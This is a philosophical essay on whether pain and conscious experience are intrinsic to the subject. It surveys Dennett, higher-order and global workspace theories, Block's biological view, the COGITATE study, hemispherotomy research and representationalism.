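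To get further, we would have to show that awareness of a pain is part of the pain and not a relation to something distinct. Lewtas (2014), in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, distinguishes what an experience presents, the presenting of it and the subject it is presented to, but suggests that these may be one thing. One of his reasons is that none can exist without the others. That isn't enough to show that they are one thing, because a crock and your seeing of it can't exist without each other either, yet they are different things.

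Reid claimed that he couldn't separate a pain from the feeling of it, even in imagination. This is a better reason to think experience is intrinsic, because pain differs here from a rock, which we can easily imagine without anyone seeing it. If Reid is right, awareness is internal to the mental state that is the pain. But that wouldn't show that the same state would hurt in a different mind or with a different history.

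### What introspection reveals

If you attend to an ache, it seems to have a quality of its own, apart from what caused it and what it makes you do. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom Lewtas quotes, say that we can't capture the perceived redness of a sunset by listing its causes, its effects and its similarities to other experiences, and that it seems "as intrinsic as squareness".

Some philosophers combine this with a principle called Revelation, which Mørch associates with Galen Strawson and Philip Goff. According to Revelation, having an experience gives us direct insight into what consciousness is. If Revelation is true and consciousness appears to us as intrinsic, then it is intrinsic.

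Lewtas contrasts experience with what physics describes. Scientists learn about things through their effects on senses and instruments, so they learn what things are disposed to do. An electron, as physics describes it, is a bundle of such dispositions. Armstrong complained that mass, charge and momentum tend to dissolve into relations between objects, and that physics doesn't describe what those objects are like in themselves. Lewtas argues that if physicalism is true, everything consists of such relations and dispositions. He concludes that physicalism is false because, in his view, some properties of experience are neither relations nor dispositions and don't reduce to them.

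Russellian monism, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, also starts from the claim that physics describes only what matter does, but it adds that consciousness, or something closely continuous with it, is what matter is in itself. Its supporters think this explains how experience can affect the physical world. If experience were separate from matter, it might have no physical effects, because physical events already seem to have sufficient physical causes. But if experience is what has the dispositions that physics describes, it is part of those causes.

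These arguments use the word "intrinsic" in two senses. Lewtas doesn't count a thing's structure or its dispositions among its intrinsic properties, although perfect duplicates always share their structure. Mørch reports Derk Pereboom's distinction between absolutely and comparatively intrinsic properties. An absolutely intrinsic property doesn't supervene on any extrinsic properties, while a comparatively intrinsic one supervenes on the relations between its bearer's parts, or on other extrinsic properties of those parts. Having longer legs than arms, for example, is comparatively intrinsic to a person. Perfect duplicates share both kinds of property.

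So even if physics describes only relations, a physicalist can say that the woman's toothache is intrinsic to her, as a pattern of relations among her neurons. Lewtas's argument is a problem for physicalism only if some property of the toothache is absolutely intrinsic. Even if Russellian monism is true, a whole person's experience may have no such property. If each particle in the woman's brain had an absolutely intrinsic quality, and her toothache consisted of many of these qualities in a certain arrangement, the toothache would still be only comparatively intrinsic to her.

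In the argument from introspection, the bearer of the intrinsic property is the experience itself. If the argument succeeded, it would prove more than the vat argument, because an ache that hurt purely because of its own quality would hurt in any mind that contained it. But the argument needs introspection to show that the ache doesn't depend on anything else, and we can fail to notice a relation that exists, just as we can study a banknote without seeing the institutions that make it money. Revelation would solve this problem only if it gave us insight into the whole nature of an experience. In that case, as Mørch notes, it arguably also shows that consciousness isn't built out of purely physical things, so a physicalist who believes that pain is intrinsic can't easily rely on it.

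### Coffee and dollars

Daniel Dennett thinks that introspection misleads us about experience. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he attacks the traditional view that qualia, the ways things seem to us, such as the taste of coffee, are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible in consciousness. He agrees that experiences have properties but denies that any of them are special in these ways. He thinks our first mistake is to suppose that we can separate how orange juice tastes to someone from what causes the taste and how the person reacts to it.

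In Dennett's best-known example, two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, used to love Maxwell House coffee and no longer like it. Chase says the coffee tastes just as it did six years ago, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds and the coffee tastes different.

Either man could be mistaken. The taste may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, and Sanborn may misremember how the coffee used to taste. Tests might help, since it would be hard to believe that Chase had remembered a taste accurately for six years if he couldn't recognise a coffee in a blind tasting after a few minutes. But Dennett argues that if the taste and Chase's standards had both changed a little, we couldn't determine from introspection or physiology how much each had changed. Chase's wife tells him that adding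 the dislike changes the experience, and he gradually comes to agree.

If she is right, the taste isn't intrinsic to whatever state the coffee first produces in Chase, because it depends partly on his reaction. This challenges the claim that an experience has its quality whatever the rest of the mind does. But Chase's reaction is also part of Chase, and a duplicate of him would dislike the coffee just as much. So the example doesn't undermine the vat argument, which keeps the whole brain the same.

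Dennett (2005), in *Consciousness*, suggests how a relational property could come to seem intrinsic. He imagines naive Americans who ask of a foreign price, "How much is that in real money?" They accept that the value of a yen is just what you can exchange it for, but they feel that a dollar has something more, which Dennett calls its vim. By definition, vim is independent of anything a dollar can buy, so no economic theory could explain it. But we have no reason to believe in vim, and so no reason to think economics has left something out. Dennett thinks the same is true of qualia if we define them as intrinsic properties of experiences, independent of all their causes and effects.

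Dretske makes a similar point with hearts and fuel gauges. On reflection, whether something is a heart seems to depend on its history, though we might at first assume that any exact duplicate of a heart is a heart. Pautz replies on behalf of phenomenal internalists that we give up this assumption after a moment's thought, whereas the conviction about experience persists. The Americans would presumably also give up their belief in vim if someone explained to them how money works.

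Someone who believes that pain is intrinsic can add that it differs from money in another way. The feeling that a dollar has vim is separate from the dollar, so the feeling can be mistaken. But if your tooth seems to hurt, it hurts, and no explanation of why it seems to hurt could show that it doesn't. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) quotes Levine as insisting that a theory of consciousness has to explain experiences themselves and not merely our judgments about them. Dennett replies that this adds nothing, because experiences you have no beliefs about are as inaccessible to you as to anyone else. And if you have a false belief about your experience, it is the belief that we need to explain.

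That reply isn't convincing for pain. If Dretske is right, a chicken can be in pain without having any belief about it, and we would still want to explain why the chicken hurts. But Levine's point supports only the claim that pains really hurt. It doesn't show that a pain would hurt in every duplicate of the sufferer, and someone with a toothache could be as wrong about that as the Americans are about dollars.

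Dennett's attack doesn't show that this further claim is false either. An intrinsic property needn't be ineffable or private, and we can be wrong about it. Shape is intrinsic, but we can describe it, measure it and misjudge it. In the essay on money, Dennett suggests that being conscious involves telling things apart, noticing that we do so, and preferring some of our own states to others. In *Get Real*, he proposes that the fine physical details of how a system carries out such functions can serve every purpose for which philosophers wanted qualia, and he says that these details supervene on the system's physical constitution. If so, the woman's physical duplicate would share them. Her toothache could then depend on relations, as the value of a dollar does, even if all those relations were between parts of her.

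## The view that a state is felt because of its place in the mind

Two kinds of theory explain how the woman's toothache could depend on relations between parts of her. Higher-order theorists think that a mental state is conscious because the person who is in it represents herself as being in it. Global workspace theorists think it is conscious because her brain broadcasts its content to many other systems, including those for speech, memory and planning. On either view, two people could be in the same sensory state while only one of them felt anything, because only she represented herself as being in it or only her brain broadcast its content. Being conscious would then be extrinsic to the sensory state, though the toothache could still be intrinsic to the woman.

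Other philosophers and neuroscientists think that the difference between a felt state and an unfelt one lies within the state itself.

### Being aware of one's own states

Higher-order theorists want to explain how conscious perception differs from unconscious perception. An early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after daydreaming for part of a journey. He doesn't seem to have been conscious of the road, but he must have been seeing it, or he would have crashed. Another example is blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can grasp objects there with about 80% of normal accuracy or better.

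A natural view is that the driver saw the road but lacked awareness of seeing it. David Rosenthal, the best-known higher-order theorist, starts from what he calls the transitivity principle, that a mental state is conscious only if you are conscious of being in it. Mandik explains in *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness* that this isn't circular, because being conscious of something, in Rosenthal's sense, is just perceiving it or thinking about it, and you can do that unconsciously.

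For Rosenthal, the woman's toothache is conscious because she has a thought that she is in pain. The thought must not seem to her to rest on observation or inference. If she believed she was in pain only because the dentist had told her so, that belief wouldn't make the pain conscious. Usually she isn't conscious of the thought itself. She would become conscious of it only through a further thought about it, which is what happens when she introspects. So the theory doesn't lead to an infinite series of thoughts, each making the previous one conscious.

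William Lycan instead thought that we perceive our own mental states with a kind of inner sense. According to the current edition of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he has since given up this theory because he now thinks some sort of attention to a state is enough to make it conscious. He sees little reason to believe that attending to a state involves representing it.

Rosenthal's theory resembles the crock model in that awareness is distinct from its object. But a protopain is a condition of the tooth, whereas Rosenthal's thought is about a mental state. Dretske himself rejected higher-order theories, and in 1993 he offered a counterexample. You look carefully at two patterns of spots that are identical except for an extra spot in one. You consciously see that spot but never notice that the patterns differ. Dretske concluded that you can have a conscious experience without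 being aware that you are having it. Rosenthal and others replied that you may have been aware of seeing the spot without being aware that it made the patterns differ. This reply seems right, so the example doesn't refute the theory.

Animals are a more serious problem. Researchers disagree about whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences, and if chickens can't, Rosenthal's theory seems to imply that a squawking chicken feels no pain. Rocco Gennaro, another higher-order theorist, replies that many animals do think about minds. For example, if another animal has seen a scrub jay hide its food, the jay may come back alone and hide it somewhere else. But nearly any behaviour like this may have a simpler explanation, in which the animal thinks about what is in another animal's line of sight and not about what that animal experiences.

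It is also doubtful that we have enough thoughts. Someone looking at a painting by Van Gogh is conscious of many colours and textures that she couldn't describe. Does she have an unconscious thought about her experience of each one? Peter Carruthers once avoided this problem by requiring only that an experience be available for such thoughts, but he later abandoned higher-order theories. Another reply is that we are conscious of less than we suppose, since many people fail to notice quite large changes in a picture even while looking at it.

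### Broadcasting

Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version of it. As Block describes the theory in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness*, sensory signals activate rival coalitions of neurons towards the back of the brain. A successful coalition triggers activity in the frontal cortex, which helps to keep the coalition active. The coalition's content is then available to all the systems that report, reason, evaluate, decide and remember. According to the theory, a conscious state is just one whose content is broadcast to these systems in this way.

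Suppose the woman takes an absorbing phone call in the waiting room. Signals from her tooth still reach her sensory cortex, but they lose the competition and she feels nothing. When the call ends, they win, and she can complain to the receptionist, decide to take a painkiller and remember the pain afterwards. On this theory, there is nothing more to her pain's being conscious than that. She doesn't need any thoughts about her own mind, so chickens are less of a problem for this theory than for Rosenthal's.

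This theory may not make being conscious extrinsic. Frontal activity helps to sustain sensory activity, so a sensory state that wins the competition usually becomes stronger or lasts longer than one that loses. The two states are then not duplicates, and to test whether consciousness is extrinsic to a sensory state, we would need to compare exactly similar states, only one of which was broadcast. A workspace theorist might also say that the conscious state is the whole pattern of activity, including its frontal part. Broadcasting would then be a relation between parts of the conscious state, and being conscious could be intrinsic to it.

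Ned Block thinks the theory mistakes an effect of consciousness for consciousness itself. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for rationally guiding speech and action. A thirsty person with blindsight would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. But such a person lacks both experience and access, so the example doesn't show that experience is what allows us to use information.

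The example doesn't show that experience consists in access either. If Block is right, the two usually occur together because an experience often causes the brain to broadcast its content. Access would then be an effect of experience rather than part of what constitutes it.

### Consciousness within the state

Block prefers a biological theory, on which an experience is a certain kind of brain activity and being broadcast is one of its effects. His main example is MT+, an area of the visual cortex that responds to motion. Damage to it can remove the experience of motion, and magnetic stimulation can make people see flashes of movement that isn't there. A very weak response in MT+ has no effect on what a person can do, but a stronger one may influence her guesses about what is in front of her. If MT+ also sends signals back to lower visual areas, Block thinks there is reason to believe that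 what it represents is at least potentially conscious.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed the best-known theory based on such loops. On his view, recurrent processing within the sensory cortex can be enough for a conscious experience, without the frontal areas that make the experience available for report. Malach (2006) defends a similar idea on the grounds that when people are absorbed in what they perceive, the networks for perception and those for cognitive access seem to work against each other. This suggests that perceptual awareness doesn't depend on a higher system that reads off what the senses represent.

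Even so, Block doesn't think that consciousness is wholly intrinsic to an area like MT+. He says no one believes that a section of visual cortex in a bottle would be conscious. He discusses the suggestion that the cortex must also have active connections with the top of the brain stem, which many anaesthetics appear to disable. So Block and workspace theorists agree that a sensory area needs some connections to the rest of the brain, but they disagree about which ones, and perhaps about whether those connections are part of the experience or only keep the area in the right condition to produce it.

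Block's main argument for the biological theory is that nobody can yet explain why the neural basis of an experience is the basis of that experience rather than of another one, or of none. Higher-order theorists think that combining an unconscious representation of red with an unconscious thought about it produces a conscious experience of red. Block compares this to a made-up theory on which thoughts about thoughts about thoughts are conscious whenever the number of levels is prime. We would wonder why prime numbers mattered, but only because the theory says they do. Block thinks the higher-order theory creates its own mystery in the same way, and that the broadcasting theory does so in a slightly different way.

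This argument seems to count against Block's theory as well. Neither an active visual area nor a signal to another area is conscious when it occurs alone, so it is unclear why a loop of such signals should be. Block would answer that his theory acknowledges this mystery, but acknowledging it doesn't explain it. Higher-order theorists can also reply that he is asking for too much, because we can have good reason to think consciousness consists in a certain relation even if we can still imagine one without the other.

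Self-representational theorists try to combine the two approaches. Uriah Kriegel and Gennaro, partly inspired by the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, agree with Rosenthal that a conscious state is one we are aware of, but they think the awareness is part of the state. On Gennaro's version, the woman's conscious toothache consists of a sensory state and a thought about it. Being conscious is then intrinsic to the whole state but extrinsic to its sensory part.

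This may seem merely to redraw a boundary. We could also treat a rock and your seeing of it as a single complex object. Being seen would then depend on how the object's parts were related, but the rock itself would be unchanged. Kriegel answers that a real psychological process must integrate the two parts, so that the whole has effects the parts wouldn't have separately. If there is such a process, the complex is a genuine unit and not just an arbitrary grouping.

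Vincent Picciuto points out that a sensation of green might still become integrated with a judgment that one is experiencing yellow. He suggests that the higher-order part of the state contains the sensation it is about, just as a quotation contains the words it quotes. Kriegel thinks we are always aware of our own experiences, at least faintly, but Gennaro doubts that he has any such background awareness when he is busy putting together a bookcase or watching a film.

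### The problem of the rock

In 1993 Alvin Goldman raised a now-famous objection to higher-order theories: "A rock does not become conscious when someone has a belief about it" (quoted in Brons 2017, *The Problem of the Rock and the Grammar of Consciousness*). Why, then, should a mental state become conscious when someone has a belief about it?

A rock doesn't begin to feel anything when it becomes a crock, either. If the woman's sensory state becomes conscious only in the way a rock becomes a crock, it is hard to see why the change should matter to her.

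Lycan replied that rocks aren't mental states, and only mental states can be phenomenally conscious. This is true, but it doesn't explain what thinking about a mental state adds to it. Besides, higher-order theorists accept that I can think about one of my beliefs without the belief coming to feel like anything. They usually say that a state must have the rich, fine-grained content of a sensation before a higher-order thought can make it phenomenally conscious. That rules out both rocks and beliefs, but we can still ask why a thought should have this effect on sensations.

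Rosenthal replied that the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove, that consciousness isn't a relation. If we picture consciousness as an inner glow, it seems absurd that a thought about something could make it glow. But if being conscious is a relation, a state can become conscious without changing internally, just as Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died. Alex Byrne answered that Goldman doesn't need the assumption. Someone could start from the fact that thoughts don't make rocks conscious and conclude that consciousness isn't a relation to a thought. Byrne is right that this argument doesn't beg the question, but it isn't strong, because mental states differ from rocks in many other ways.

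Brons thinks the whole problem comes from a confusion about grammar. If John is eating a steak, then John is eating, and we can drop the thing acted on. If Jane opens a door, then the door opens, and we can drop the person who acts. "Conscious" can work both ways. If Jake is conscious of his thought about breakfast, we can say that Jake is conscious or that his thought is. Calling the thought conscious means only that someone is conscious of it, not that it is conscious of anything. A rock can be conscious in that sense too, but this is just an odd way of saying that somebody is aware of the rock.

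This removes the absurd consequence that thinking about a rock would give the rock a mind, but it doesn't explain why a toothache hurts. As Block says, we could call a representation of red "conscious" merely because there is a thought about it, but that would be a trivial sense of the word. We want to know why there is something it is like to be in the state.

Rosenthal argues that higher-order thoughts affect what experiences are like. His evidence is that wine tastes different to people after they take a wine-tasting course, and that someone who studies classical music may begin to hear the oboes as distinct from the clarinets. If new concepts can change an experience, perhaps thoughts are responsible for there being something it is like to have the experience at all. But "oaky" describes the wine and "oboe" describes the source of a sound, so neither is a concept of an experience. The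 examples therefore suggest that we perceive the world differently when we learn new ways to classify it, which someone who rejects higher-order thoughts can accept. And even if thoughts about our experiences did change them, the thoughts might just be causes of the change.

Gennaro and Robert Van Gulick give a better reply: unlike a rock, a sensation can become part of a larger mental state that includes awareness of it. This works well for those who think awareness is part of the conscious state. Rosenthal can't give quite the same reply, because he thinks a sensation and the thought about it are separate and either can occur without the other.

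### Thoughts about states that do not exist

People can have false thoughts about their own minds. Mandik imagines three people who all have the higher-order thought that they are having a visual experience of a red apple. The first person's thought is true. The second is having a visual experience of a green apple. The third isn't in any visual state, so her thought is "empty". Does she have a conscious experience of a red apple?

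If a conscious state is an existing state that someone has a thought about, the third person has no conscious experience, because there is no such state. Jonah Wilberg accepts this and thinks she merely seems to herself to have one. Berger, in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, objects that consciousness was supposed to be a matter of how one's mental life seems. The third person would sincerely say that she saw a red apple, and we normally take such reports as good evidence of what someone consciously sees. Wilberg's answer is even harder to accept for pain, because if Kripke is right, nobody can merely seem to be in pain.

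Rosenthal thinks that the third person does have a conscious experience, because a suitable thought is enough for one. He cites dental patients who feel pain when the dentist drills a tooth, even though the relevant nerves are dead. Apparently their fear, together with the noise and vibration of the drill, makes them think they are in pain. Once someone explains this, they feel only the vibration. If the woman in the waiting room had such a tooth, Rosenthal would say that she consciously felt pain without any sensation of pain for her thought to be about.

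However, the patients' expectation of pain may have caused a real sensation of pain, just as expecting relief can reduce pain. In that case, their higher-order thoughts would be about a real sensation. The example shows that someone can feel pain in a tooth with no working nerve, as people do in missing limbs, but it doesn't show that a thought alone could produce the feeling.

If an empty thought is enough, it is unclear which state is conscious. It can't be the sensation, because there isn't one. The higher-order thought isn't a good candidate either, since Rosenthal holds that such thoughts are usually unconscious. He once suggested that the conscious state is "notional", meaning that it exists only in the sense that Santa Claus does. But a state that doesn't exist can't really be conscious, just as Santa Claus can't really be jolly, even though we say he is.

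Berger answers that consciousness belongs to people and not to their states. Calling the woman's toothache conscious would then be shorthand for saying that she is aware of herself as having a toothache. An adverbial theorist could say something similar.

If empty thoughts are enough, then when the woman becomes conscious of her toothache, she gains a property that depends only on her thought, and the sensory state doesn't gain an extrinsic property. Mandik's three people differ in what exists outside their thoughts, but everything would seem the same to all of them.

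Her experience may still not be intrinsic to the thought, because a pattern of firing in the brain presumably isn't a thought about pain just because of its shape. On most theories, it is about pain because of how it relates to other things, such as the woman's other thoughts, what normally causes it and what it makes her do. What she feels would then depend on these relations. If some of them extend beyond her, as they seem to for thoughts about arthritis, her duplicate on the distant planet might have a different thought and therefore a different experience. A higher-order theorist who holds that experience is intrinsic to the subject has to show that thoughts about experiences don't depend on anything outside her for their content.

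Block objects to empty thoughts on the grounds that pain is awful, and he sees no reason why the mere thought that one is in pain should matter in the same way. We wouldn't expect a thought about pain to be unpleasant and agitating just because pain is, any more than we'd expect a thought about a fire to be hot. Rosenthal and Josh Weisberg reply that if it seems to you that you are in terrible pain, that is terrible enough. Their reply is plausible if "seems" already means that it hurts. But they also think that this seeming consists in having an unconscious thought, and Block doubts that having a thought could amount to hurting.

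A blog post called *Phenomenally HOT* describes Block's distinction between modest and ambitious higher-order theories. A modest theory explains only which mental states we are conscious of and leaves open whether a sensation could feel like something when we aren't conscious of it. Block's objection applies to ambitious theories, on which higher-order thoughts also explain why there is something it is like to be in pain. Gennaro can partly avoid the objection because he thinks a conscious pain requires both a thought and an existing sensation, and the sensation could be what makes the pain awful.

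### A colour area cut off from the brain

In 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett proposed a thought experiment that makes the disagreement clear. Suppose surgeons isolate the part of a patient's visual cortex that processes colour, but it keeps responding to colours exactly as before. When they show her a red apple, she can't say that it is red, remember its colour or use that colour to choose between apples. She sincerely says that she doesn't see any colour.

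If a conscious experience of red is just the right kind of activity in the colour area, this patient has one, whatever she says. If the experience also requires broadcasting, she doesn't have one, because the signals from her colour area don't reach anything else. Cohen and Dennett thought it absurd to say that she has the experience. They also argued that no evidence could ever confirm it, and that a theory separating consciousness from all its functions is therefore not scientific.

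Block thinks people could have experiences they don't know about. But given what he says about cortex in a bottle, he needn't think a completely isolated colour area would be conscious. A fairer test of his view would leave the area's connections to the brain stem in place and cut only those that let the patient think and talk about colour. Block could then say that she experiences red without having access to the experience.

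Lamme answers that reports shouldn't always decide whether someone is having an experience. We can start with people who can tell us what they see and find out which neural process occurs when they see something consciously. If it is recurrent processing, we can take recurrent processing as evidence of experience in someone who can't tell us. Scientists often extend a measure in this way. But the people we started with also had access to what they saw, so our evidence would fit just as well with the theory that experience requires both recurrent processing and access. Pautz raised this objection to a similar argument for phenomenal internalism.

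Cohen and Dennett's complaint about evidence also applies to their own view. The isolated area can't affect what the patient says, so we would expect her to deny seeing red whether or not the area was conscious. Her denial is therefore at most evidence that any experience in the area isn't hers, not that the area has no experience.

But suppose the isolated area is one that is normally active when people are in agony, and the patient is chatting cheerfully with her nurse. If there is agony in the area, it is unclear who is suffering, since it doesn't seem to be the patient. The switch in another galaxy raised a similar worry, that a toothache could stop without the sufferer ever being able to report it. That worry favoured the view that pain is intrinsic to the whole person, but here it counts against the view that pain is intrinsic to one small part of her.

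### Looking for the broadcast

Neuroscientists can at least test whether the brain does what workspace theorists think it does. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the COGITATE consortium, which included supporters of workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory and researchers who favoured neither. The members agreed in advance on the theories' predictions and on what would count as a failure, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

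In the experiment, 256 people looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Of these people, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains measured, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They had to watch for particular targets, but the researchers were especially interested in the images that didn't matter for the task, because brain activity during these was less likely to reflect the effort of deciding and responding.

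The workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw, with a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did, and that areas there would stay synchronized.

Some of the results fit workspace theory. From electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, the researchers could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object about 70% of the time, compared with more than 95% for areas at the back of the brain. But they couldn't tell from the prefrontal electrodes or scans which way a face was pointing, although they could from areas at the back. And none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts of activity.

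The rival theory's predictions did better, but only in part. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the image, but the synchrony between areas was brief. The measure of synchrony the researchers had chosen in advance supported neither theory. With another measure, they found brief links between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to faces or objects, at about the time workspace theorists had predicted.

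The result about faces is a problem for workspace theory. People could presumably see which way the faces were pointing, so if seeing this consists in broadcasting it through the prefrontal cortex, that area should show some trace of the direction. But electrodes cover only part of the cortex, and information that is present may be hard to detect. These limits are a less plausible explanation for the missing second burst because, as *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out, the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and the researchers found clear responses elsewhere in the brain when the images disappeared.

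Workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. They could also keep the central idea of broadcasting but change their view of where it happens, as Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge.

The results also bear on some higher-order theories. If the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience, we should find that content there. But a higher-order theorist may think that the prefrontal cortex only makes content in the visual areas conscious, or, like Gennaro, that most higher-order thoughts don't need the prefrontal cortex. Other evidence about this region is mixed. Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found conditions in which people identified what they saw equally well but reported seeing it consciously at different rates, and the difference was associated with activity in part of the prefrontal cortex. But extensive prefrontal damage doesn't seem to eliminate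 conscious experience, whereas damage to the visual cortex can cause blindness.

None of this shows whether broadcasting is part of an experience or one of its effects. Everyone in the COGITATE experiment could see the images clearly, so the researchers weren't comparing felt states with unfelt ones. Even if every prefrontal electrode had shown both bursts, Block could have said that people first had the experience and then had access to it.

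### Islands of awareness

Surgeons sometimes perform an operation a little like Cohen and Dennett's. In a hemispherotomy, they cut the connections between a large part of the cortex, which may be an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain to stop seizures from spreading in children with severe epilepsy. The disconnected cortex stays inside the skull with its blood supply intact. Afterwards the child can still talk and act, using the other hemisphere. This raises the question of whether the disconnected cortex still has experiences.

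In 2020 Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", streams of consciousness that receive nothing from the senses and have no effect on behaviour. One of their possible examples was a disconnected brain hemisphere, which might have something like dreams, although a child with such a hemisphere could never tell us about them.

Early brain scans left this open. In *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (2020), Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues studied two children. Blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere had fallen, but its networks were still active, and a computer classifier matched their activity to that of patients in a minimally conscious state. A later study of more patients found that all the usual resting networks survived in the disconnected hemisphere, though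 they were less distinct from each other. But some of these networks also persist in people in a coma, under anaesthesia or in deep sleep.

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of ten awake children. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the side and back of the brain in the other three. The researchers compared recordings from the year before surgery with recordings from at least six months after it, excluding any stretches that showed epileptic activity.

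After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced large, slow waves, under two cycles per second, like those of deep sleep. The strength of its signal also fell with rising frequency as steeply as is typical of deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. A steeper fall tends to go with a lower level of consciousness. Compared with a reference group of other children, the connected side's activity resembled wakefulness and the disconnected side's resembled deep sleep. In some children, this sleep-like activity had lasted for years.

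Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness. That seems reasonable, but people sometimes have experiences in deep sleep and under deep sedation. Researchers also developed the measure by studying people whose brains were still connected, many of whom could later say whether they had experienced anything. Nobody can check the measure this way in an isolated hemisphere, because it will never be able to give such a report.

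Suppose the disconnected cortex has no experiences at all. Workspace theorists might take this to show that a sensory state needs connections to the rest of the mind in order to be conscious. But cutting the connections also changed what was happening inside the cortex. Researchers have found similar slow waves in isolated slabs of animal cortex and in slices of brain tissue in a dish, so the isolation itself probably produces them. (Separating the hemispheres from each other doesn't seem to be enough. According to *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, adults who have had that operation don't begin to sleep with one hemisphere at a time.)

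The brain itself has changed, as it did in the room without oxygen. If experience is intrinsic to activity in the cortex, we would expect it to disappear when slow waves replace waking activity. We would expect the same if experience constitutively depends on connections to other parts of the brain. Cohen and Dennett avoided this problem by supposing that their colour area carried on exactly as before, but the activity of real cortex changes when it is isolated.

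Perhaps scientists could one day stimulate the disconnected cortex so that it behaved just as it does in someone awake, but there would still be no way for it to produce a report. Even if they later restored the connections and the patient seemed to remember a dream, that wouldn't show whether the cortex had an experience while it was isolated. She might be remembering such an experience, or she might be experiencing for the first time information that the cortex had stored unconsciously.

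An entire hemisphere also differs greatly from a colour area, because it has its own frontal cortex as well as sensory areas. If it were active in the right way, it might broadcast information to itself, and a workspace theorist could then agree that it was conscious. Rosenthal could agree too, if it had thoughts about its own states. The three children in Colombo's study who kept their frontal connections on both sides are closer to the imaginary patient, because the region surgeons disconnected contains sensory areas but no frontal cortex. If anyone found waking activity in a region like that, Lamme would have a reason to think it was conscious, but Dennett would not.

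## The view that experience depends on the world and on history

Workspace theorists and higher-order theorists disagree about which connections make a state conscious, but they mostly look for those connections inside the head. Dretske agreed that an experience is in the head, but in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) he argued that what makes a brain state an experience lies outside the head, mainly in the past. Similarly, a souvenir can sit on your shelf, but it is a souvenir because of a holiday you took years ago.

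Tye and Lycan have defended versions of phenomenal externalism, the view that what an experience is like depends constitutively on the subject's surroundings or history. If they are right, the woman in the waiting room and her duplicate on the distant planet might feel different things, even though their teeth, nerves and brains match exactly.

### What experiences represent

Suppose a flash bulb goes off and leaves a green after-image in front of a white wall. You seem to be experiencing something green, but nothing on the wall or in your brain is green. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) presents this as an argument against materialism, because a green thing that is neither inside your head nor outside it doesn't seem to be physical.

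Representationalists answer that the green thing doesn't exist. Your experience represents a green spot in front of the wall, much as a story can represent a winged horse. When you look at a ripe tomato, your experience represents it as red, and the tomato really is red. If you hallucinated a tomato just like it, your experience would represent the same redness, but there would be no red tomato. On this view, the qualities we find in experience are properties that the experience represents things as having, not properties of the experience itself.

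Representing a property can't be enough to make a state an experience. We can represent red by writing the French word "rouge" or by sending the English word in Morse code, and neither message feels like anything. Representationalists therefore say that an experience has to represent in a special way. Tye requires that the representation not depend on the subject's concepts and that it be "poised", or ready to influence what the subject believes and wants. Lycan appeals to the state's functional role. But they agree that once a state represents in the right way, the properties it represents determine its sensory quality.

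On this view, the woman's toothache represents a disorder in her tooth. The theory developed from the act version of the perceptual model, so phantom pain isn't a problem for it.

Many philosophers make an exception for pain because they think of it as a brute feeling that isn't about anything. Bain, in *Sensation and Representation*, admits that pain can seem this way but argues that being in pain consists entirely in representing something. Tye's account of throbs and twinges suggests how this might work. *Is Pain Representational?* defends the opposite view, arguing that we have no concepts for labelling the properties that pains supposedly represent. Lycan takes a position in between. He thinks that a headache represents its throbbing quality but not its awfulness, so what it represents is only part of what it is like.

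### Looking at a tree

The best-known argument for representationalism comes from Gilbert Harman. He says that if you look at a tree and try to attend to features of your visual experience, you will find only features of the tree, such as its colour, its shape and how it looks from where you are standing. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because we seem to see through the experience to the world. Tye and Tim Crane think the same is true of pain. If the woman tries to attend to her toothache, she attends to her tooth.

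Earlier we saw Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use introspection to support the opposite conclusion, since the redness of a sunset seems as intrinsic as squareness. Representationalists can agree that the redness seems intrinsic. But if Harman is right, it seems intrinsic to the sky, so we would need another argument to show that anything is intrinsic to the person who sees the sunset.

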